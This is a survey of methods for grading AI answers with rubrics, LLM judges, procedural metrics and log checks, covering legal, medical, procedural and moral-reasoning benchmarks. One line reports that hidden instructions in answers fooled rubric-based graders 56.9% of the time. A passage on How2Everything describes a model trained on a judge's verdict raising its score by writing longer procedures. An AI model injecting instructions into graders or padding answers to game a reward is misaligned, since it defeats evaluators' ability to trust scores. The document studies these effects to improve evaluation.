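The table applies a five-item rubric to the trace 4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 8, which ends with the answer $8.

| Weight | Item | Does it apply to the trace? |
|---|---|---|
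| +3 | States that the change is 8 | Yes |
| +2 | States that the pens cost 12 | No |
| +2 | Subtracts its figure for the cost from 20 | Yes |
| +1 | Gives the answer in dollars | Yes |
| −3 | Gives a false result for the subtraction | Yes |

The score is (3 + 2 + 1 − 3) / (3 + 2 + 2 + 1), or 3/8. The trace 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 9 contains only one mistake, but the same rubric gives it 2/8 because it loses the three points for the answer and also incurs the penalty. A teacher who cares more about method than luck would need different weights. The score depends on what the rubric's author thinks matters, even though it looks like a measurement.

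A score can also be negative. An answer that meets none of the positive items and incurs the penalty gets −3/8. Akyürek and colleagues average a system's scores, then raise the average to zero if it is negative. Rao and Callison-Burch raise each negative score to zero before averaging. If a system gives one perfect answer and one that scores −3/8, it gets 0.31 under the first method and 0.50 under the second.

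The wording of an item can change the score too. If the author replaced the −3 penalty with a +3 item for not giving a false result, the same trace would score 6/11 instead of 3/8. PRBench has an alternative score that avoids this problem by subtracting the lowest possible total, here −3, from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which gives 6/11 with either wording. However, a blank answer then gets 3/11 just for avoiding the fault.

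Items that reward the absence of something can also confuse a judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Two judges passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked the criterion as met. PRBench avoids such wording by having every item describe something present in the answer, good or bad.

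### Agreement on expert-written rubrics

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, according to Nagl. That comparison covered 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about criteria physicians wrote for a single conversation. In October 2026, Han and Kim had five newer judges from three companies grade the same kind of material. The judges' majority verdict had a macro-F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority, compared with 0.619 when using HealthBench's official grading prompt.

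For PRBench, two experts and three model judges marked every rubric item for answers to 101 questions.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The comparison is fair because each judge's figure is the average of its agreement with each expert separately. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were slightly ahead of the experts on kappa and slightly behind on macro-F1, so they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But a kappa of 0.59 between two experts is modest for items that are supposed to be objective. Nagl cites another professional benchmark, ProfBench, where experts agreed almost perfectly on yes-or-no criteria, so agreement probably depends a good deal on the content of the items.

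Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar difference when two judges graded AI research systems' reports against expert-written items. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the items about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth.

Human-graded examples can still help when the model has a rubric. On students' answers to university chemistry questions, Gemini 3 Flash matched human graders on 78.0% of 819 yes-or-no items. Adding five graded answers to the prompt raised this to 80.7%. In an earlier study, a much smaller model trained on graded answers to the same questions had reached 86.8%.

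### Does task-specific content raise agreement?

Nagl compares 19 evaluations of automatic graders for legal answers and concludes that a task-specific rubric raises their agreement with human graders more than anything else does. Without task-specific guidance, automatic graders sometimes barely agreed with humans. Open models grading German criminal-law exams without a rubric or sample solution had correlations near zero with the human grades. In another study, a judge based on G-EVAL's general approach had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.08 with legal experts.

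Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, tested 27 models on the same 71 criminal-law scripts and on 16 scripts from a public-law mock exam. They varied what the judge received along with the student's script. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa for some of the judges, with criminal law first in each cell and public law second.

| Judge | Neither aid | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
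|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.17 |

For GPT-5 and Gemini, the rubric helped more than the sample solution, and both together helped most. But both aids together made GPT-5.1 worse on both exams, and GPT-5.2 did slightly better on criminal law with the sample solution alone than with both. Despite these exceptions, the paper describes performance as improving steadily with more information.

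The first column somewhat exaggerates the benefit of the rubric because the prompt with neither aid also lacked the course instructor's grading guidance, which all the other prompts included. The comparison between the rubric and the sample solution doesn't have this problem.

The table suggests another reason for the near-zero correlations in the earlier criminal-law study, which used Llama 3 and Mixtral models. GPT-5 reached 0.31 on those scripts without either aid, while Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.06 with both. The older models were probably too weak for the task and might have graded poorly even with a rubric.

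GPT-5's agreement of 0.91 with the instructor in public law matches that of human assistants who used the same rubric. But the figure comes from 16 scripts on one case, and the instructor who set the reference grades also wrote the rubric. Agreement was lower in criminal law, where the scripts were about four times as long. There, a legal expert wrote the rubric afterwards from the instructor's guidance, and that rubric may not have reflected the intended weighting.

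A US study independently supports this. Cope and colleagues, whose study both Nagl and Al Zubaer and colleagues summarise, had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four law-school finals. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used their rubrics, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Scoring each rubric element separately brought no further gain.

*BenGER* makes it harder to attribute a judge's agreement with human graders to question-specific rubrics alone. Its judge used general criteria but also had a sample solution, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. A judge may simply need information about the particular question, in whatever form.

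A language-model judge can also grade badly when given task-specific content. In a Polish study covered in Nagl's review, the judge received the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but still gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Rubrics also provide little protection against manipulation. In another study, 56.9% of attacks that hid instructions in answers succeeded against rubric-based graders.

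Nagl builds rubric judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review in their favour. Nagl also notes that many of the studies don't report how well their human graders agreed, and that some reuse the same scripts. Still, the gains from task-specific material in the German and American exams are large enough to make it a sensible default. The fall in GPT-5.1's agreement is a good reason to test each judge with and without such material.

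### When comparing answers works better

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers were much better at ordering answers by quality when they compared them in pairs than when they used a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers took part, and for each task a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs.

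| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If 17 independent judgments are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. A 13-point advantage in single judgments therefore grows to about 29 points after pooling, which helps a benchmark with many graders more than a teacher working alone.

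The better answers were also usually longer, so Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the worse ones that were longer than the better ones, and collected another 300 comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance is associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have favoured the better answer about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. This adjustment may be too large, since a thorough legal answer often has to be longer, and it applies only to the pairwise results.

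The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to this test. The three versions differed in broad qualities such as depth and nuance, whereas a rubric usually checks for particular content. About three quarters of the item-by-item comparisons between versions were ties. Nagl points out that real answers differ more in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect that. The researchers had also used a pairwise model judge to confirm that the quality levels could be told apart, which may have favoured pairwise grading.

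All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also picked out the better answer more often when comparing pairs than when scoring with a rubric. GPT-5.4 awarded more positive points to the better answers but also deducted more from them, which cancelled the gain. When the penalties were removed, its rubric scores recovered the intended order much better, though the lawyers' scores changed little. Negative items therefore need testing with the judge that will use them.

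Pairwise comparison looks like the better choice for ranking systems on work like this. A rubric is still needed to find out what an answer got wrong, or whether it is good enough to pass.

### Clearer rubrics and stricter judges

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether fixing the wording without any human grades would help. They divided existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and found those on which five judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these criteria and, as a control, an equal number of others in the same way.

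On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069. Rewriting the control criteria had almost no such effect, so the method had found real ambiguities. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and on a set of chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

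The likely reason is that the judges' disagreement doesn't show which meaning the human graders intended. Suppose a rubric for Ann's purchase requires "working", and judges disagree about whether 20 − 12 = 8 is enough. If a model rewrites the rubric to accept any equation, all the judges will pass the trace, but the teacher may have wanted to see where the 12 came from. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean.

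Judges and experts can also differ in how strictly they apply the same rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 machine-learning experts assess research plans written by two versions of a model. The majority verdict of three strong judges had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. The experts marked 73.8% of rubric items as satisfied for one version and 79.8% for the other. Goel and colleagues call the experts lenient because they usually passed an item if the plan addressed it at all. The judges had to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific or having no overlooked flaws.

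The judges do seem to have been stricter. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 24.1% of the items for reference plans based on published papers. But these plans were often vague, and the experts did not grade them, so the two pass rates can't be compared directly. The strictness was partly deliberate. The researchers had found that smaller judges were too lenient, so they had the judge used in training list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

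### Rubrics written by models

Having a model write rubrics avoids the expense of expert ones, but *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with rubrics written by people. It had judges choose between two answers with no rubric, with their own rubric or with a human one. Giving the judges more computing time didn't close the gap between their own rubrics and the human ones. Since the judge and the prompts stayed the same, the difference must come from the rubrics and not from the judge's ability to apply them.

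In Goel and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and wrote 15 rubric items for each research goal, and Claude Sonnet 4 selected the best 10. Experts rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan. This figure, like PRBench's 93.9%, covers only the items on the list, so a rubric could consist entirely of necessary items and still omit the most important one. *RubricBench* also measures recall, the share of items in the human rubric that the model's rubric includes, which detects omissions.

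Llama was also given the whole paper, whereas the judges in *RubricBench* wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone. A model with good source material has less to invent. Nagl notes that the comparisons in which generated rubrics fell short of expert ones didn't provide a reference solution. Even with a solution, the model still has to decide how many points each step deserves and which other approaches are acceptable.

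Using a model to edit an expert's rubric is less risky if the model adds nothing. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite rubrics once and told it not to add requirements, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. In *ResearchRubrics*, by contrast, having a model expand the experts' items lowered the judges' agreement with people.

General criteria can also make a specific rubric more useful. Goel and colleagues trained a small model to write research plans, using a judge's rubric scores as the reward. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the plans on both the specific items and the general guidelines. The model satisfied 29.7% of the items when the reward had used both, 20.9% when it had used only the guidelines and 19.8% when it had used only the specific items. The final test favoured training on both because it graded on both, but training on the specific items alone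 did no better than training on the guidelines alone. The guidelines are meant to catch plans that mention every specific item but are still vague or unworkable.

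## Metrics for procedural questions

A procedural question is about how to do or compute something, such as how to make cake flour or how much change Ann gets. A good answer lets someone who follows it reach the goal. In *ProMQA*, Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about videos of people following recipes. They distinguished missing steps and steps in the wrong order from errors in measurement, preparation, technique, temperature and timing.

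Written instructions go wrong in much the same ways. The examples below come from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) and *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing step | Instructions for turning ordinary flour into cake flour never add the cornstarch. |
| Wrong step | Instructions for blurring a video-call background have the user choose a replacement picture. |
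| Wrong order | A chemical preparation adds the drying agent before heating instead of at the end. |
| Unmet precondition | An owner sells a share of a flat before the co-owners have had their 30 days to buy it. |
| Missing quantity | A recipe for glazed nuts leaves out the cooking times and heat settings. |

### Why one omission can void the answer

The cake-flour plan, written by Llama 3.1 8B, has five steps, which include measuring the flour, sifting it several times and storing it in an airtight container. Each step is sensible, so a judge that averaged the marks for the steps could give the plan full marks, even though the result is still ordinary flour. The plan for selling the flat covers four of the five reference steps, so it would score 80% for coverage despite omitting a legal requirement.

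Averages become more misleading as procedures get longer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of its ten-step procedures will have no errors. Chang and colleagues found that each additional step reduced the odds of a procedure passing by about a fifth, after controlling for its topic, resources and length.

A plan can omit a step or option from the reference and still work. One plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running left out an option that the reference included, but this changed only the format of the output. A metric for instructions therefore has to distinguish faults that stop the user from reaching the goal from those that don't.

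### Critical failures in How2Everything

Chang and colleagues extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000, spread evenly over 14 topics, as a benchmark. The model under test receives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. Their scoring method, How2Score, gives a judge the goal, the reference procedure and the model's procedure, and has it list every critical failure. A critical failure is an omission, extra action, contradiction, severe vagueness or other deviation that prevents the user from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable. A procedure passes only if the list is empty:

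score = procedures with no critical failure / all procedures

The reference is meant to be one example of a correct procedure, and the judge's instructions allow harmless additions and changes of order that don't affect the outcome. But the instructions also describe the reference as guaranteed to work and tell the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. One worked example treats soaking red lentils for 30 minutes instead of 8 hours as a critical failure, although red lentils simmered in water, as in that recipe, don't need soaking. Staying close to the reference probably makes verdicts more consistent but fails some sound alternatives. The references are also imperfect. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of them as reasonable ways to reach the goal.

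To check the judges, three people marked 200 procedures that needed no specialist knowledge. In early trials, some annotators had called every difference from the reference critical, while others had missed obvious failures in fluent text. Krippendorff's alpha in those trials was 0.273. After better training and a qualification test, alpha rose to 0.593 for whether a procedure contained a critical failure. Annotators agreed less on where the first failure occurred, with an alpha of 0.307, which is a good reason to score the whole procedure as pass or fail.

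GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the annotators on 83.0% of the procedures. Chang and colleagues trained a cheaper judge with 8 billion parameters on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts, and it agreed with the majority on 80.5%. This judge was about equally accurate on procedures that the majority had failed (79.6%) and passed (81.4%). These percentages correspond to 78 of 98 failures and 83 of 102 passes, which gives a kappa of 0.61.

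Individual annotators agreed with the other two 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, but this may overstate human accuracy. No whole number of procedures out of 200 gives 84.7%, so the calculation probably left out some procedures on which the other two annotators disagreed, and those would be the hard ones.

The pass rate depends heavily on the judge. The same Qwen3 8B procedures had a pass rate of 38.5% with the small judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the ranking of the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models stayed the same when several judges scored them. The method is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what share of their instructions would work.

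Length also affects the score. In early experiments, rewriting a procedure in more words, without meaning to add information, could raise its score. When trained with the judge's verdict as a reward, Qwen3 8B reached 67.0% by writing procedures 1.53 times as long as the references. With an added reward for staying close to the reference length, it reached 48.6%. Some of the extra words may have supplied useful times and quantities, but the result is a good reason to control length when comparing models.

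The benchmark leaves out pure calculations, which are easier to check by their results, and lists whose steps can go in any order.

### Separate marks for coverage and order

A single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show which skill a model lacks. Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models on several skills, using the same 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. The models had to choose a missing step from four options, find a step that didn't belong, and put shuffled steps back in order. They also wrote complete plans, which a judge checked for critical failures. The table shows the success rates of four of the models.

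| Model | Missing step | Wrong step | Order | Plans without a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 53.6 |

Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B were about equally good at finding a wrong step, but Qwen was much better at ordering steps. Across all the models and settings, ordering had a rank correlation of 0.96 with writing valid plans, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that tests like this could estimate plan quality with fewer resources. But ordering scores can be misleading for a single model. Qwen3 4B wrote far fewer valid plans than Llama despite its better ordering, and a rank correlation doesn't reflect the size of such an exception.

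Coverage and order can also be measured on a model's own answer. Coverage is the share of reference steps that appear in the answer. To measure order, *EvolMem* (Shen, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract the answer's steps, then finds the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed (the longest common subsequence). The length of this series is divided by the number of reference steps.

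If the reference is steps 1 to 5 and the answer gives 1, 3, 2, 5, coverage is 4/5. The longest common subsequence is 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 5, so the order score is 3/5. This score also falls when a step is missing, even if the remaining steps are in order. Dividing instead by the number of reference steps in the answer removes that effect.

| Answer | Coverage | Common subsequence / reference steps | Common subsequence / steps present |
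|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1, 2, 3, an unneeded step, 4, 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The first two answers get the same score in the third column, although one has a step out of order and the other is unfinished. The third column is the product of the other two (4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 in the first row), so reporting only coverage and the last column loses no information.

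None of these scores penalises the unneeded step in the last row, which might be harmless, such as wiping the counter, or harmful, such as throwing away the mixture. The scores also treat every missing step as equally important, so they complement the check for critical failures but can't replace it.

### When the order doesn't matter

One of Chang and colleagues' references is a nine-step recipe for a Bolivian pork stew. Steps 1 to 5 cook the pork, step 6 boils potatoes in a separate pan, and step 7 does the same for white corn. A cook could prepare the potatoes and corn first without harming the stew. But the order 6, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 scores only 7/9, because its longest common subsequence with the reference has seven steps.

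Hasegawa and colleagues store each recipe as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with arrows from each step to the steps that depend on it. A metric based on such a graph can count only the orderings that matter:

order score = required orderings respected / required orderings among the steps present

If steps 2 and 3 of the five-step reference both depend on step 1 but not on each other, the answer 1, 3, 2, 5 loses no marks for swapping them but loses a coverage mark for omitting step 4. Someone has to draw the dependency graph, and a missing arrow would let a harmful change of order go unpenalized.

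GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid plans for 92.1% of the procedures but restored the reference order for only 63.0%, and for 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Harmless changes of order may explain part of this gap, because the ordering test counts any other sequence as wrong, while the judge of the plans accepts a different order if the necessary actions are there. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure how many alternative orders were sound.

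### Errors carried forward in calculations

In a calculation, one wrong number can make every later number wrong. Examiners therefore often judge each later step against the writer's own earlier result, a rule known as error carried forward.

Suppose Ann shares her change equally between two children. The correct working is 4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8, and 8 ÷ 2 = 4.

| Trace | Judged against the correct values | Judged against the writer's earlier result |
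|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 14 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 20 − 14 = 6 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | Wrong | Right |

Comparing each step with the correct values gives 0/3, which counts one mistake three times. Carrying the error forward gives 2/3 for the method. The final answer, $3, still gets no marks for correctness.

If the second step were 20 − 14 = 8, the trace would end with the right answer, 8 ÷ 2 = 4, but score only 1/3 for method because it contains two separate errors. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) similarly gave zero to models' solutions to university problems when a model forced the correct value out of flawed steps.

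A rubric can penalize a mistake twice even when the judge applies every item correctly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes a proof in which one conceptual error led to several missed checkpoints and a further deduction for a major error. Such double penalties could reduce a partly correct proof to 0 out of 7. One solution is to deduct marks only where the mistake first occurs and to word later items so that they don't depend on it. For example, a solution that miscalculates a cost as 14 instead of 12 can still satisfy the item "subtracts its figure for the cost from 20", but not "calculates 20 − 12".

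Carrying errors forward can also be too generous. If the trace starts with 4 × 3 = 20, the remaining steps are 20 − 20 = 0 and 0 ÷ 2 = 0, which follow from the error but show little skill. In proofs, a false start can make the later work meaningless. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student who applied a valid theorem to a wrongly constructed graph. A judge using ordinary step-by-step reasoning added up credit for separate rubric items, though the proof deserved 0. Repeated runs gave similar grades, so a majority vote would not have helped. A marking scheme therefore needs to specify when a later step still earns credit, for example only if it is about as hard as it would have been without the mistake.

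The rule is meant for grading a person's or a model's method. It makes little sense for instructions, because a cook who leaves out the cornstarch won't get cake flour, even if the later steps follow logically. The same is true of a calculation when an engineer needs the result.

*RealMath-Eval* has a similar-sounding follow-through rule, but it only covers how the judge should interpret unclear work. The student gets credit for what is on the page, and an earlier error still counts against them.

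### Attaching each mark to a step

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* applies the carried-forward rule by telling the judge to assume, when checking a step, that the previous steps are correct. The judge also sees the correct final answer, which could lead it to fail a step like 6 ÷ 2 = 3 because the final answer should be 4. Leaving out the answer would avoid this.

In a sample of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. The second figure includes steps that correctly continue from an earlier mistake, so a step counted as right may still contain wrong numbers. A single mark for the whole solution would reward many wrong steps and penalise many right ones.

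To avoid this in training, the researchers rewarded each step separately, using the step number that the judge gives with each rubric verdict. Two of the authors checked the judge on 664 items from 100 solutions. They agreed with it on whether an item applied in 89.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76. When both they and the judge named a particular step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the authors may have read the rubric the way they had designed the judge to apply it, and independent graders might agree less. The 80.7% figure also excludes cases where only the judge or only the authors named a step. The judge named the same step on 99.7% of repeated evaluations, so its disagreements with people were mostly not random.

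Rewarding individual steps raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when it received one rubric score for the whole solution. In a separate check on 30 competition problems, all 14 solutions with right answers had entirely correct steps when the model was rewarded for individual steps, compared with 10 of 12 under the single score. The second comparison is too small to establish much, but the accuracy results suggest that scoring individual steps can be useful even when the judge sometimes chooses the wrong step.

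### Checking a procedure with code

When an AI agent uses software tools, a log records each action, so a program can check the procedure without interpreting prose. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One rule is:

G(search → F cite)

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so an agent that searches must later cite something. Other rules cover which tools the agent calls, how often, in what order and with what inputs. The program then calculates:

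compliance = 1 − weight of broken rules / weight of all rules

Elkoussy and Perez give a low weight to rules about exact inputs because one early arithmetic error can make every later input wrong. This reduces the penalty but doesn't apply the carried-forward rule, since each later input still counts as an error.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models and found that a model can score poorly on procedure even when it usually gets the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. They attribute many of the order errors to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should be made in sequence. But the rules come from one reference run per task, so some may forbid an order that works equally well.

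The compliance score is also an average. Elkoussy and Perez point out that a medical agent that skips a required check for contraindications is not correct, even if its recommendation is right. If that check carried 5% of the weight, an agent that skipped only that check would still score 0.95, so essential rules need a separate pass-or-fail result. The same software can test some rules before each call and block a call that breaks one.

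In a separate experiment, models answered questions about computer code. A formal check passed an answer if every name, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool's output. A language-model judge read the same 1,917 traces and decided whether each one supported every factual claim in its answer. The check and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The percentages below were calculated from the published rates.

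| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check passes | 2.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Formal check fails | 3.9% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Total | 6.4% | 93.6% | 100% |

Most of the agreement comes from answers that both the judge and the formal check rejected, and chance alone would produce about 75% agreement. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. The figures don't fit this conclusion, because the check failed more than half of the answers that the judge considered supported.

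There were no human labels, so the low kappa doesn't show whether the check or the judge was more accurate. One known weakness of the check is that it automatically passes refusals that contain no names or numbers to verify. The comparison also provides no evidence about the rules for the order and number of calls, which are much easier to define exactly.

Code is the better choice when the rule is exact and the program can read the relevant facts directly. It can check arithmetic, convert units, compare a quantity with an allowed range, and count or order the calls in a log. Once the steps have been matched, it can also calculate scores for coverage and order. If the answer is a program, running it on test cases is even better.

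A judge is more useful for deciding whether "sift in the cornstarch" and "combine the two powders" describe the same step, whether an instruction is too vague to follow, or whether an omission prevents the user from reaching the goal. Experts still have to write or review the rules for specialised procedures, because a program applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one.

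## Metrics for normative questions

A normative question is about what someone ought to do, or how a norm applies to a case, such as whether a hospital should disclose a harmless error. Two people can know the same facts, reason well and still disagree.

Some answers are still wrong. Hardly anyone would defend the answer "No, and the nurse should delete the entry from the patient's record". Final correctness therefore becomes a looser condition. For Ann's change, the condition is a = y, where a is the final answer and y is the reference answer. For the hospital, it is:

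a ∈ D(q), and t supports a

D(q) is the set of defensible answers to the question q, and t is the trace. If D(q) contains both "yes" and "no", the grader has to base most of the marks on the argument. The table lists what a grader can look for instead of a single correct answer.

| Criterion | How an answer about the hospital could fail it |
|---|---|
| Considerations identified | It discusses the risk of a lawsuit but not the patient's interest in knowing. |
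| Facts tied to norms | It cites a duty of honesty without explaining whether the duty covers an error that had no effect. |
| Conflicts weighed openly | It lists honesty and needless worry, then picks one without giving a reason. |
| Conclusion fits the argument | It argues that patients have a right to know, then recommends silence. |
| No harmful advice | It tells the staff to alter the record. |

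An answer can pass all five and reach either conclusion. One writer might argue that trust depends on patients hearing about every error. Another might argue that the news would only frighten the patient, and that an internal report is enough for the hospital to learn from the mistake.

### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 1,000 moral dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria written by experts. It calls its subject procedural moral reasoning, where "procedural" refers to the process of moral thought, not to how-to questions. In 58.6% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person. In the rest, an AI system must decide what to do itself, such as whether to give fewer hints to chess students who have come to depend on it. Each dilemma ends in a choice between two actions.

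The 53 experts had training or experience in moral philosophy, and 64.2% had a doctorate. They wrote 20 to 49 criteria for each dilemma and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero. A second expert reviewed every rubric. The last column of the table gives the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied, by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one.

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Satisfied |
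|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | How the considerations interact and which matter most | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | The available actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

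The paper's text gives lower averages than its table for some dimensions, such as 41.5% for logical process, but the results for individual models support the table. The high harmlessness figure is less impressive than it looks, because an empty trace would satisfy every negative criterion.

One published rubric grades answers to a dilemma about a climbing expedition. The leader can push on to collect medical data, or turn back because Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 3 points for weighing at least two competing values and 3 for stating a clear conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

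### The judge and the length correction

To choose a judge, Chiu and colleagues had two experts mark three models' answers to 100 of the dilemmas. The experts' agreement on whether the answers met each criterion had a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then took one expert's marks, chosen at random, as the truth. They calculated each candidate judge's macro-F1 for each of the three models and each of the two roles, adviser and agent, and reported the lowest of the five scores. GPT-5 came first with 77.5. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3 for about an eightieth of the cost, so the researchers used it for the rest of the grading.

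If two graders pass the same share of criteria, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2. The experts' kappa therefore corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 87.5, well above any judge's score. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges because their scores are for their worst category, but a second expert would probably still have been more reliable.

Another limitation is that the judge was tested on essays of about 500 words, while the main results are for thinking traces. For closed models, these traces are often summaries produced by the provider, which can leave out points the model considered. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, satisfied only 26.9% of the logical criteria. In the chess case, it lost marks for not linking dependence on the AI to worse tournament results. Its published trace reads like a summary under headings, so the model may have made the link in reasoning that the summary left out.

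Longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion. To allow for this, the benchmark has a second version of the score:

corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters

This correction is severe. It lowers a score of 60 to 30 for a model whose traces average 2,000 characters, and raises a score of 40 to 80 for one whose traces average 500. It assumes that a model should earn twice the score for writing twice as much, which no model can do indefinitely because the maximum score is fixed. Among the five model families with more than one size, the largest model came first in none before the correction and in four after it. The measured effect of model size on moral reasoning therefore depends heavily on how the scoring accounts for length.

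### The printed formula rewards harmful advice

The formula for a single answer is:

score = sum of sgn(p) × r × p / sum of |p|

Here p is a criterion's weight, and r is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. The sign function, sgn(p), is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, so sgn(p) × p is always positive. Meeting a negatively weighted criterion therefore raises the score, although the paper's text describes the opposite.

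The expedition rubric has positive weights totalling 45 and two negative criteria of −3 each, one for recommending that Alex be left behind and one for claiming that one option is universally correct. Under the printed formula, an answer that meets every positive criterion scores (45 − 6) / 51, or 0.76, if it avoids both faults, and 51 / 51, or 1, if it commits both.

Removing sgn(p) corrects the direction, as does defining r as whether the answer satisfies the criterion, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the fault. With either change, the two answers swap scores. The paper uses this definition of r elsewhere, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula. The formula also runs from −1 to 1, while the text describes scores from 0 to 100. Adding 1 to the result and multiplying by 50 converts it to the 0 to 100 scale.

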